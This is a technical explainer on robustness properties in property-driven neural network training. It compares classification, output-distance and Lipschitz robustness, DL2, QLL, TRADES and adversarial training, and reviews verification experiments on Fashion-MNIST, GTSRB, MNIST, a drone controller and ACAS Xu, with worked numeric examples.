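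For an illustrative network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, and average weight magnitudes of 0.01 in one layer and 0.1 in the other, this comes to about 7.84 × 10 = 78. The one-input network above satisfies the property with $L = 100$. Flinkow and colleagues, whose 2025 framework paper shares two authors with the 2022 study, correctly state that ReLU networks are Lipschitz-continuous. The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that for any $L$ fixed in advance, some network has output-distance robustness but fails Lipschitz robustness with that $L$.

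*Lipschitz constant* usually refers to a stronger condition than the one in the table. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines it as the smallest $K$ for which the network is $K$-Lipschitz, a condition on every pair of inputs. Lipschitz robustness compares each data point only with its neighbours. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ is Lipschitz robust with constant $L$ around every point, but Lipschitz robustness around the data points does not constrain the network on inputs outside their balls.

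Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and $\eta$ is above 0.5. The true class then has more than half the probability, so no other class can match it. The implication can fail with $\eta = 0.4$. If the first class is the true one, the output (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) meets the threshold but gives the wrong label. The reverse implication can also fail, because (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gives the right label but does not reach a threshold of $\eta = 0.52$.

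The threshold 0.52 comes from DL2's appendix, where it is given as a log-probability, which is impossible because log-probabilities cannot be positive. Casadio and colleagues treat it as a probability. If the appendix is missing a minus sign, the threshold is instead a probability of $e^{-0.52}$, or about 0.59. The implication holds in both cases.

### Stable outputs and stable labels

Neither output-distance robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with two hypothetical images of a seven. The network gives one an 85% probability of being a seven and the other, which is ambiguous, only 51%. The table adds an output limit of $\delta = 0.1$ for illustration and assumes that the rest of the probability goes to nine.

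| Probability of "seven" | Label | Output moves by | Classification robustness | Output-distance robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | Stays seven | 0.02 | Holds | Holds |
| 85% → 45% | Becomes nine | 0.40 | Fails | Fails |
| 51% → 91% | Stays seven | 0.40 | Holds | Fails |
| 51% → 49% | Becomes nine | 0.02 | Fails | Holds |

On the ambiguous image, one property can hold while another fails, and vice versa. Casadio and colleagues conclude that classification robustness gives the wrong result on such images, because it allows a large, unfounded jump in confidence to 91% but rules out a two-point drop to 49%. This criticism is fair if someone uses the probabilities. If a system acts only on the label, the jump has no effect, but the drop changes the label and therefore what the system does.

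They also say that the two properties agree on images with high confidence, but for these images the output limit guarantees a constant label and the reverse does not hold. Let the lead of the true class be its output minus the highest other output. If every output moves by at most $\delta$, the true class's output can fall by at most $\delta$ and any other can rise by at most $\delta$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2\delta$. A correct label with a lead above $2\delta$ at $\hat{x}$ therefore holds throughout the ball. The clear seven has a lead of 0.70, far above the required 0.2, while the ambiguous one has a lead of 0.02. The reverse fails because a drop in confidence from 85% to 60% can break the output limit without changing the label.

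The same argument turns a Lipschitz bound into a guaranteed radius. With constant $L$, the lead shrinks by at most $2Lr$ at distance $r$, so the label cannot change up to a distance of lead$/(2L)$, as long as this lies inside the region where the bound holds. With $L = 2$, the clear seven keeps its label up to a distance of 0.175 and the ambiguous one up to 0.005. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, calls such a radius a certificate. A network with a known Lipschitz bound provides one without a separate verifier.

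### Labels, thresholds and decision boundaries

Classification robustness and strong classification robustness need the true label. Output-distance and Lipschitz robustness compare the network's outputs at the original and perturbed inputs, so training can also use unlabelled inputs. These two properties apply to regression too.

A network can satisfy either of these two properties while misclassifying the input. If it classifies a seven as a nine with 95% confidence everywhere in the ball, its output-distance loss is zero. Casadio and colleagues count this as an advantage. Their total loss is $\alpha$ times the ordinary loss plus $\beta$ times the logical loss, and they want $\alpha$ to control accuracy and $\beta$ to control robustness. If the logical loss referred to the true label, $\beta$ would affect accuracy too. Keeping the two separate makes the weights easier to interpret, but the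 logical loss then does nothing to correct a wrong prediction that stays the same across the ball.

Classification robustness has no threshold beyond $\epsilon$. Strong classification robustness adds $\eta$, which is easy to understand as a probability. Output-distance robustness adds $\delta$, the permitted change in the output. Lipschitz robustness adds $L$, which is the hardest to choose because it relates a distance between outputs to a distance between inputs. Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean for a digit's probabilities to change by at most twice as much as its pixels. They still consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of the four.

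The thresholds also depend on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but divides every output movement by 100. A network can therefore meet a limit on its scores by shrinking them, without becoming more robust. Cross-entropy discourages this, because scores close to zero mean nearly equal probabilities and a high loss, but the strength of this effect depends on the weight given to cross-entropy. Classification robustness does not change under rescaling.

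The two classification properties also assume that no decision boundary, where the correct label changes, crosses the ball. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with 0 labelled seven and 0.15 labelled nine, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Every input between 0.05 and 0.1 lies in both balls and would have to be classified as both a seven and a nine, so no network can satisfy the specification. Casadio and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for most datasets because these assign one label to each input. But an image with one label can still be ambiguous, because whoever labelled it had to pick one.

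Output-distance robustness can always be satisfied, for example by a constant network, but for the same two points it conflicts with accuracy. Both outputs must lie within $\delta$ of the output at an input in the overlap, so they can differ by at most $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a network that gives "seven" a probability of 0.9 at 0 must still give it at least 0.7 at 0.15, where the right answer is nine. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the compromise between accuracy and robustness.

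### The 2022 verification experiment

Casadio and colleagues tested how training for one property affects the others. They used Fashion-MNIST and a version of GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs, reduced to ten classes and 12,660 greyscale training images. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and ten outputs. They clamped the outputs between −100 and 100 because Marabou cannot handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

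For each dataset, they trained a baseline with cross-entropy alone and three networks with an added DL2 loss, one each for strong classification, output-distance and Lipschitz robustness. The settings were $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.52$, $\delta = 10$ and $L = 10$, with distances measured in the maximum norm. Cross-entropy had a weight of 1 and the DL2 loss a weight of 0.2. They chose the training inputs with PGD and trained for 100 epochs.

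Marabou then tried to prove classification, output-distance and Lipschitz robustness around 200 test images. The table gives the percentage of images for which it succeeded.

| Trained for | Fashion-MNIST, classification | Fashion-MNIST, output distance | GTSRB, classification | GTSRB, output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
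| Output distance | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Lipschitz robustness itself was verified for 0.0% of the images for all eight networks. (The figure of 65.8% cannot be a share of exactly 200 images, since it would mean 131.6 of them, so either the number of images was different or the figure contains an error.)

The rise from 0.5% to 65.8% shows that training for the property in question matters. Any loss of accuracy was small in the versions with 100 hidden units, the only ones with reported accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, training for output distance left accuracy at 88.2%, and Lipschitz training lowered it to 86.6%. On GTSRB, both kinds of training gave accuracy slightly above the baseline.

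Casadio and colleagues also conclude that one should train for the stronger Lipschitz property to verify the weaker output-distance one. Their settings do not allow a fair test of this. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, the Lipschitz target implies $\delta = 1$, but the test used $\delta = 10$, which was also the target of the network trained for output distance. The Lipschitz network was therefore trained to a limit at least ten times stricter than the one it had to meet.

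This difference matters because DL2's loss is clipped at zero. Suppose the search finds an input at the edge of the ball where the output has moved by 6. The output-distance loss with $\delta = 10$ is zero, so this input no longer affects training. The Lipschitz loss is 6 − 1 = 5, so training keeps reducing the movement. The network trained for output distance stops near the limit, where a slightly worse input that the search missed would break the property, while the network trained for Lipschitz robustness gains a wide safety margin. A network trained for output distance with $\delta = 1$ might have been verified just as often. The experiment therefore supports training for a stricter target than the one to be verified, but it does not show that the Lipschitz form adds anything.

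The zero for Lipschitz robustness is also ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the property is not yet feasible to verify with solvers such as Marabou. But they do not separate images where Marabou found a violation from images where it failed to decide, so the networks may have violated the property.

A simple calculation could have helped to tell these apart. Around almost every image, a ReLU network is linear in some small neighbourhood. To get the largest ratio of output movement to input movement there, one sums the absolute derivatives of each output over the 784 pixels and takes the largest sum. If it exceeds 10, Lipschitz robustness with $L = 10$ fails for every ball size. Checking this takes ten backward passes per image. On Fashion-MNIST, the output of the Lipschitz-trained network moved by at most 10 within a distance of 0.1 of each image, which allows average slopes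 of up to 100 from the centre to the edge of the ball. A network can therefore be verified as output-distance robust on every image and still violate Lipschitz robustness on every image.

The row for strong classification robustness gives little evidence about that property. Its target of 0.52 makes sense for probabilities, and Casadio and colleagues assume a softmax output in their theoretical discussion. But their networks output scores clamped between −100 and 100, and the threshold apparently applied to those. A true-class score of 0.52 does not ensure correct classification if another class can score 50. On Fashion-MNIST, training for this property raised verified classification robustness from 1.5% to 2.0%, and on GTSRB from 0.5% to 1.0%. Casadio and colleagues interpret this as a small confirmation that training for the stronger property helps with the weaker one, but each increase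 is one image in 200 and could easily be chance.

Classification robustness rose far more, to 34.0%, for the Lipschitz network on Fashion-MNIST. Casadio and colleagues note that their theory does not predict this, but the rule about leads could explain it. A label is safe if the true class leads by more than twice the output's movement, so less movement protects more labels unless the leads also shrink. On GTSRB, the Lipschitz network passed the output-distance test for 97.0% of the images but the classification test for only 4.5%. The output-distance limit of 10 guarantees a label only where the lead exceeds 20, which may have been rare. Training may also have shrunk the scores overall, which would satisfy the limit without protecting any label.

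Testing with PGD attacks instead of the verifier gave similar results. The Lipschitz-trained networks resisted violations of both output-distance and Lipschitz robustness better than the networks trained for output distance. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against output-distance attacks. Every network did worst against Lipschitz attacks, and only the Lipschitz-trained network on Fashion-MNIST showed some resistance to them.

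### A tight output limit on MNIST

In their 2025 MNIST experiment on output-distance robustness, Flinkow and colleagues used a much larger ball, $\epsilon = 0.3$, and a limit of $\delta = 0.05$ on every output. They trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs and used GradNorm, which adjusts loss weights during training, to balance the logical loss against cross-entropy. The "fuzzy logic" column is for a logic with truth values between 0 and 1.

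| Measure (%) | Cross-entropy only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| Constraint security | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

The fuzzy logic reached practically the same security as DL2 but lowered prediction accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2.34 for DL2. The two logics score a comparison differently, which changes the size of the gradients and so the balance with cross-entropy. Their different rules for "and" and "or" cannot explain the accuracy gap, because the property contains only one comparison.

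If 96.96% of the test digits have the right label and 92.38% meet the output limit under attack, at least 89.34% do both. By the rule about leads, each of those digits would keep its label under that attack if its true class leads by more than 0.1. Whether it does depends on the scale of the outputs. A lead of 0.1 is modest if the outputs are probabilities, but if they are raw scores, training could have met the limit partly by shrinking them.

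The results may also be slightly too high, because Flinkow and colleagues calculate the three measures on the test set and report whichever of the last ten epochs has the highest product. No verifier checked the networks, so the property may actually hold for fewer than 92.38% of the digits.

### Robust regression for a drone controller

Both studies of a gliding drone train a network that outputs one number, the position of the drone's centre of mass. Because this output is not a class, output-distance and Lipschitz properties are the natural choices. Flinkow and colleagues trained for a Lipschitz property with $L = 0.3$ over a band of positions around the target path. Under attack, the network trained without a logical loss satisfied the property at none of the test points, compared with 71.88% for DL2 and 93.75% for fuzzy logic. The networks trained with a logical loss imitated their training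 data much less closely, as the typical prediction error rose about fivefold with DL2 and sixfold with fuzzy logic.

Kessler and colleagues added the ratio loss described above to the controller's regression loss and then used Marabou for verification. They could not include the input distance in the formula, so they replaced the Lipschitz property with a fixed limit on how far the output could move. Lipschitz robustness with constant $L^*$ implies a limit of $\epsilon L^*$, but their definition and their code use $L^*/\epsilon$. The limit they tested is therefore looser by a factor of $1/\epsilon^2$, which is a million for $\epsilon = 0.001$. The printed code also checks only whether the output falls too far, not whether it rises too far.

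With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $L^* = 0.00001$, the limit in the code is 0.01. Marabou proved this limit for 17.0% of the training points with the ordinary network and 23.9% with the Lipschitz-trained one. With a limit of 0.1 at the same radius, it succeeded for 98.5% and 99.7%. Kessler and colleagues call the improvement marginal. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, Marabou timed out on the ordinary network at the three strictest limits before it had verified 100 points, but it produced results for the Lipschitz-trained network at all three. This suggests that training for smoothness may also make verification faster, although one pair of networks is weak evidence.

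## When property-driven training is the same as adversarial training

Each of the four robustness properties has its own logical loss, but adversarial training uses none of them and maximizes the ordinary classification loss instead. Researchers still treat it as a special case of property-driven training. Fischer and colleagues write that adversarial training aims to enforce a specific constraint, which DL2 can express. In a 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues likewise present well-known robustness properties as special cases. These claims are true only for particular choices of loss and search.

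### Four conditions for an exact match

Let $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ be the cross-entropy at input $x$ with label $y$, and let $B(\hat{x})$ be the ε-ball around the data point $\hat{x}$. Mądry and colleagues minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)}\Big[\max_{x \in B(\hat{x})} \ell(x, y; \theta)\Big].$$

Most property-driven methods minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)}\Big[\alpha\,\ell(\hat{x}, y; \theta) + \beta\,\ell_Q(x^*, y; \theta)\Big],$$

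where $\ell_Q$ is the logical loss, $x^*$ is the input that the search finds in the region $R(\hat{x})$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The two methods produce the same network if four conditions hold:

1. The region $R(\hat{x})$ is the same ε-ball, measured in the same norm.
2. The logical loss equals the classification loss up to a constant and a positive factor: $\ell_Q = a\,\ell + b$ with $a > 0$, where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every input and every $\theta$.
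3. Both methods run the same search, with the same start, steps and restarts, and that search maximizes the loss.
4. There is no extra loss on the clean (unperturbed) input, so $\alpha = 0$.

The constant $b$ has no gradient, and the factor $a$ only rescales the parameter updates, which a different learning rate can undo. With Adam, which Fischer and colleagues use, the learning rate hardly needs to change, because Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The search also visits the same points, since it uses only the sign of the gradient.

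Training over a box centred on the data point, with different widths for different coordinates, is still adversarial training on rescaled inputs, because dividing each coordinate by its width turns the box into a cube. Training over the fixed box of the collision-avoidance property has no such equivalent, because cross-entropy needs a label and labels belong to data points. Training on the maximum cross-entropy over the whole box would push every input in it towards the label of one data point, and at the next training step towards the label of another.

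Suppose the logical loss is some other increasing function of cross-entropy, $h(\ell)$. The worst input stays the same, because the input with the highest $\ell$ also has the highest $h(\ell)$. But the gradient for each example is $h'(\ell)$ times the gradient of cross-entropy, which changes the example's weight in training. For instance, $h(\ell) = 1 - e^{-\ell}$ is one minus the probability $p$ of the true class. Suppose network A has a worst-case $p$ of 0.5 on each of two images, while network B has 0.99 on one and 0.1 on the other. Network A has the lower average cross-entropy, but network B has the lower average $h(\ell)$, so the two losses favor different networks.

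| Loss, averaged over the two images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p$ | 0.693 | 1.156 |
| $1 - p$ | 0.500 | 0.455 |

Cross-entropy favours A and the other loss favours B. For the other loss, the factor $h'(\ell)$ is $p$, so the badly misclassified image has a tenth of the influence it has under cross-entropy.

A different search changes the trained network even if the written objectives are identical, because each update uses only the point that the search returned. For example, training with 7 search steps generally produces a different network than training with 50.

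The clean loss matters when training has to trade it against the worst-case loss. Suppose network A has a clean loss of 0.05 and a worst-case loss of 1.2, and network B has 0.3 and 1.0. Adversarial training favours B because its worst-case loss is lower. Casadio and colleagues weighted the clean loss by 1 and their logical losses by 0.2. With those weights, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.50, so the weighted sum favours A. The clean loss can never exceed the worst-case loss $w$, because the ball contains the original input. The weighted sum therefore lies between $0.2w$ and $1.2w$. This means both objectives approach zero together, and they can rank networks differently only when the worst-case loss stays above zero.

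Adversarial training has sometimes included the clean loss, as when Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in 2014. In the 2025 framework, the clean loss has weight $\lambda$ and the logical loss has weight $1 - \lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ would remove the clean loss, but the software adjusts the balance during training. The 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues balance the two losses by the size of their gradients, so the weight would change from step to step even if the logical loss were cross-entropy.

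### A threshold on the true class's probability

DL2's robustness constraint over balls comes close to adversarial training. It requires $\log p_y(x) > \delta$ for every valid image $x$ in the ball, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class. Cross-entropy is $\ell(x) = -\log p_y(x)$. Leaving out the constant that DL2 adds for exact ties, the logical loss is

$$\max(\delta - \log p_y(x),\, 0) = \max(\ell(x) - c,\, 0), \qquad c = -\delta.$$

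This is cross-entropy shifted down by $c$ and clipped at zero, so $c$ is the cross-entropy that the property allows. A required probability of 0.52 corresponds to $c \approx 0.65$. If the true class has probability 0.3 at the worst point, cross-entropy is 1.20 and the logical loss is 0.55, and the two have the same gradient. If the probability is 0.9, cross-entropy is 0.11 and the logical loss is zero, so the image no longer affects training.

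The derivative of the clipped loss with respect to the true class's score jumps to zero as an image rises above the threshold. Just below the threshold, the derivative is the same as for cross-entropy, $p_y - 1$, which is about −0.48, nearly half its largest possible size.

At $c = 0$ the clip has no effect, because cross-entropy is never negative, so the logical loss equals cross-entropy. The corresponding property requires $\log p_y(x) > 0$, which is impossible because it means a probability above 1. Even with "≥" in place of ">", the property would require a probability of exactly 1, which a network with finite scores cannot reach. Adversarial training therefore corresponds to a property that no network satisfies, and its loss never reaches zero.

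If $c$ is negative, the loss is cross-entropy plus a constant, which also meets the condition on the loss. For example, the impossible threshold printed in the DL2 appendix, $\delta = 0.52$, gives the loss $\ell(x) + 0.52$.

The search is where DL2 departs from adversarial training. DL2's adversary minimizes the loss of the negated constraint, which is

$$\max(c - \ell(x),\, 0).$$

At $c = 0$, the adversary's objective is zero everywhere because every input already violates the property. Its gradient is therefore zero too, so the adversary returns its starting point. If the adversary starts at the original image, DL2 does ordinary training. If it starts at a random point, DL2 trains on images with random noise.

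For larger $c$, the adversary moves in the same direction as a search on cross-entropy but stops as soon as $\ell(x)$ exceeds $c$. Suppose a three-step search on cross-entropy passes through points with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1.

| Method | Cross-entropy at the point found | Loss that training minimizes there |
|---|---|---|
| DL2, $c = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DL2, $c = 0.65$ | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| DL2, $c = 1.5$ | 1.1 | 0 |
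| Adversarial training | 1.1 | 1.1 |

No single value of $c$ reproduces adversarial training. The adversary matches the usual search throughout only if $c$ is at least the highest loss it can reach, which makes the training loss zero. The training loss matches cross-entropy for every image only if $c \le 0$, and in that case the adversary does nothing.

The problem disappears if the adversary maximizes the training loss instead, as it does in both objectives by Flinkow and colleagues. With $c = 0$, the method is then adversarial training, apart from any clean loss. With $c > 0$, the search can stall wherever the property already holds, as clipped searches do. Fischer and colleagues are therefore right that DL2's loss can express adversarial training, but their published algorithm cannot perform it. Even with a search that maximized the training loss, their runs would have differed from adversarial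 training because they included a clean loss.

### The true class against every class

Classification robustness, the property that the label stays right, leads to cross-entropy more directly. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the network's raw scores. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The label is right if the true class $y$ scores at least as high as every class. (This version of the property accepts ties.) The signed loss of the comparison with class $i$ is $z_i - z_y$, which is positive when class $i$ scores higher. QLL joins comparisons with a soft maximum. With sharpness $s$ (written $p$ in the earlier formulas, where no probabilities were involved), the loss of the whole property is

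$$\frac{1}{s}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(z_i - z_y)}.$$

The sum runs over all classes and so includes the comparison of the true class with itself. That comparison is always true, and it contributes $e^0 = 1$. For $s = 1$, taking the factor $e^{-z_y}$ out of the sum gives

$$\log \frac{\sum_i e^{z_i}}{e^{z_y}} = -\log p_y,$$

which is exactly cross-entropy. The logical loss for "the label is right" and the standard classification loss are then the same function, with no threshold to choose and no clipping.

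In Appendix A.4 of the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues formalize classification robustness with a formula that includes the true class's comparison with itself. They do not mention there that a sharpness of 1 gives cross-entropy. They discuss the self-comparison only as a difficulty for the signed logic adapted from STL, whose rule for "and" behaves badly when one of its parts is exactly 0. They come closer to the cross-entropy result in the main text, where they argue that a logic for machine learning should use operations already common in the field, and choose QLL's range of values to match that of cross-entropy.

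In ordinary logic, dropping a comparison that is always true changes nothing. Here it changes the loss to

$$\log \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i - z_y} = \log\frac{1 - p_y}{p_y}.$$

This is still an increasing function of cross-entropy, so it has the same worst input, but its gradient is larger by a factor of $1/(1 - p_y)$. The factor is about 1.1 when $p_y$ is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score has magnitude $1 - p_y$, so the larger gradient always has magnitude 1. An image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty therefore affects that score as strongly as one that it gets wrong. The self-comparison prevents this by keeping the loss above zero and letting the gradient shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1.

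As the sharpness grows, the soft maximum approaches the largest of its terms. Without the self-comparison, this limit is the largest margin violation, $\max_{i \ne y}(z_i - z_y)$, which is negative when the prediction is correct. With the self-comparison, the limit can't fall below zero because one of the terms is $z_y - z_y = 0$. DL2 instead adds up the clipped differences, $\sum_{i \ne y} \max(z_i - z_y, 0)$.

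Suppose class 1 is the true class and the network gives an image the scores (2, 1, −1). For a perturbed version, the scores are (0.8, 1.2, −1), so the predicted label changes to class 2. Subtracting the true class's score from the other two gives −1 and −3 for the original image and 0.4 and −1.8 for the perturbed one. Cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-3}) = 0.349$ for the original and $\log(1 + e^{0.4} + e^{-1.8}) = 0.977$ for the perturbed image. The last two columns of the table give the size of the derivative with respect to the true class's score.

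| Loss | Original | Perturbed | Push, original | Push, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (soft maximum, $s = 1$) | 0.349 | 0.977 | 0.295 | 0.624 |
| Soft maximum, $s = 1$, no self-comparison | −0.873 | 0.505 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft maximum, $s = 5$ | 0.001 | 0.425 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| Largest margin violation | −1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| DL2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

All five losses are higher for the perturbed image. They differ most on the original image, where DL2 has no gradient and the two losses with neither a self-comparison nor a clip have a full-strength gradient.

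With two classes, the unclipped losses always agree on the worst input, because each is an increasing function of the single difference $z_i - z_y$. With three or more classes, they can disagree. Suppose the ball contains two inputs with scores (1, 0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1.2, −3), again with class 1 as the true class. Cross-entropy is 1.033 for the first and 0.806 for the second, so maximizing it selects the first, which the network labels correctly. The largest margin violation is −0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so maximizing the violation selects the second, which the network misclassifies. With ten classes, cross-entropy can come close to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ while the label is still correct. The input that maximizes the loss in adversarial training therefore need not be a violating input, even when the ball contains one.

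For other values of $s$, the formula multiplies the network's scores by $s$, takes the cross-entropy, and divides the result by $s$. Without a clean loss, the choice of $s$ would not change which labellings training can reach, because a network can multiply all its scores by $s$ by scaling the weights of its last layer, but it would still affect the course of training. With a clean loss at sharpness 1, as in the 2026 experiments, the choice also affects the compromise between the two terms.

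This affects how to read the MNIST results for classification robustness, where QLL, trained with a sharpness of 5, did far better under the verifier than the other logics. The QLL networks were in effect trained adversarially, using cross-entropy on scores multiplied by five, plus a clean loss, while the baseline had no adversarial training. The experiment therefore shows that a loss very similar to cross-entropy beat the other logical losses, but not whether QLL improves on ordinary adversarial training.

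There is little evidence on which sharpness works best. For the Fashion-MNIST rule about clothing and footwear, Flinkow and colleagues tried four values with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Marabou verified 97.4% of the tested images for $s = 1$, 90.4% for $s = 2$, 87.2% for $s = 5$ and 88.0% for $s = 10$. But the standard deviations over five runs were more than 11 points for the three larger values. Prediction accuracy rose slightly with sharpness, from 84.4% to 85.3%. This rule compares an item only with the classes of the other group, so its loss at $s = 1$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the other group's total probability to the true class's probability, rather than cross-entropy.

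### Stable outputs and TRADES

Output-distance robustness gives a different well-known objective. For probabilities, one can measure the output's movement by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{x})\,\|\,p(x)\big) = \sum_i p_i(\hat{x}) \log\frac{p_i(\hat{x})}{p_i(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two outputs changes its value.) The clipped loss for a limit $\delta$ is $\max(\mathrm{KL} - \delta, 0)$. With $\delta = 0$ the clip has no effect, and the loss is the KL divergence itself. Adding cross-entropy on the clean input gives

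$$\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)}\Big[\ell(\hat{x}, y; \theta) + \beta \max_{x \in B(\hat{x})} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{x})\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

This is the usual form of TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy on clean inputs and stability in the ball. TRADES needs the clean loss because it is the only term that contains the true label. The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no clean loss.

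As with the probability threshold, the match requires an adversary that maximizes the loss. The negation of "KL ≤ 0" is "KL > 0", which holds at any input where the output differs at all from the output at $\hat{x}$. DL2's adversary could therefore stop at the tiniest change in the output. The search also has to start slightly away from $\hat{x}$, like any search on output distance.

One could also measure the movement by the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p(\hat{x})$, which measures how uncertain the clean output is. This entropy is the same for every $x$ in the ball, so the search finds the same worst input. But the entropy depends on $\theta$, and training would lower it by making the network more confident on clean inputs. This is why the constant $b$ in the conditions must not vary with the parameters.

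The worst input in a ball can differ between TRADES and the objective of Mądry and colleagues. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the network gives an ambiguous seven a 51% probability of being a seven. We assume the remaining 49% goes to nine.

| Probability of "seven" | Cross-entropy with the label "seven" | KL divergence from the clean output |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (clean image) | 0.673 | 0 |
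| 91% | 0.094 | 0.535 |
| 49% | 0.713 | 0.001 |

Adversarial training picks the input where the correct class has a probability of 49% and the network's label has changed. TRADES picks the input where that probability is 91%, which is higher than on the clean image, and trains the network to be less confident there. The two methods differ less on images that the network labels correctly and with near certainty. If the clean output gives the true class a probability of exactly 1, the KL divergence reduces to $-\log p_y(x)$, the cross-entropy at $x$. If the probability of "seven" falls from 99% to 60%, the KL divergence is 0.459 and the cross-entropy is 0.511.

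### Is adversarial training about stable outputs?

Casadio and colleagues say that adversarial training aims for the logical property of output-distance robustness, which they call standard robustness. But their formula for adversarial training maximizes $\mathcal{L}(x, y)$, the loss with respect to the true label, and does not contain the clean output $f(\hat{x})$. They also argue that a robustness loss should refer to $f(\hat{x})$ and not to $y$, and by that argument adversarial training belongs with the classification properties.

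Successful adversarial training does produce stable probabilities. If the worst cross-entropy in a ball is $t$, the true class has a probability of at least $e^{-t}$ everywhere in the ball, and each other class has at most $1 - e^{-t}$. So no class's probability can vary by more than $1 - e^{-t}$ within the ball. For $t = 0.1$, output-distance robustness holds with $\delta \approx 0.095$ in the maximum norm.

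The converse fails for the network that classifies a seven as a nine with 95% confidence throughout the ball. Its outputs are stable, but its cross-entropy is at least $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$, so adversarial training would penalize the misclassification.

The guarantee also covers probabilities but not raw scores. Scores of (20, 0) and (90, 0) both give the first class a probability of practically 1, so their cross-entropy is nearly the same even though the outputs differ by 70. Low adversarial loss therefore does not imply the property that Casadio and colleagues verified, which limited how far clamped scores could move.

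The accuracy figures in Casadio and colleagues' paper fit the view that adversarial training and training for output distance have different targets. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.4% to 83.5% on the traffic signs, while training for output distance did not lower it on either dataset. But the two methods differed in more than their target. According to the paper, adversarial training replaced the clean loss, while output-distance training kept it and gave the logical loss only a fifth of the clean loss's weight.

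In the introduction to their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues describe adversarial training differently again, as finding a perturbation that moves the output by more than $\delta$ and then training the network to classify that input correctly. This combines the search of TRADES with the update of Mądry and colleagues, and it would work poorly on the ambiguous seven. The search would return the input at 91%, where cross-entropy is only 0.094, so the update would do almost nothing about the input at 49%, where the label is wrong. The formula later in the paper is the standard one, with the classification loss in both the search and the update.

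## Safety properties that apply only under input conditions

Adversarial training needs labelled data points, but rules for controllers usually don't refer to any. The rule "if the intruder is distant and slow, clear of conflict is never the worst advice", for example, covers a range of sensor readings and allows the controller several answers. Training for such a rule requires turning the "if" part into an input region that a search can explore and the "then" part into a loss.

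### From a precondition to boxes

In the 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues, a precondition consists of bounds on single inputs, $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and it may not refer to the network. Each bound defines a box in which input $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and every other input ranges over all its permitted values. "And" becomes the intersection of regions, "or" their union, and "not" the complement within the permitted range.

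The intersection of two boxes is again a box (or empty). It takes the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds for each input. A union or a complement is generally not a box, yet the framework's software stores a single lower and upper bound per input for each training example. A precondition with an "or" therefore has to become several properties, one per box. The split loses nothing, because

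$$\forall x \in A \cup B:\ Q(f(x)) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \big(\forall x \in A:\ Q(f(x))\big) \ \text{and}\ \big(\forall x \in B:\ Q(f(x))\big).$$

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, defines ten properties for the networks of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Property 6 has an input condition that a single box cannot represent. It requires "clear of conflict" for an intruder at least 12,000 feet away whose direction, measured from the aircraft's own heading, lies between 0.7 and π radians or between −π and −0.7. This excludes a cone of 40 degrees on either side of straight ahead, which the smallest box around both intervals would include. The property also fixes the intruder's heading as almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's, so training on that box would teach the network to advise "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter.

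Splitting increases computation because each box needs its own search, and if $k$ inputs each have two separate intervals, there are $2^k$ boxes. Training can instead pick one box at random for each example, which needs only one search per example but searches each box less often. A single search cannot cover two separate boxes, because projection returns a small step into the gap to the box it came from.

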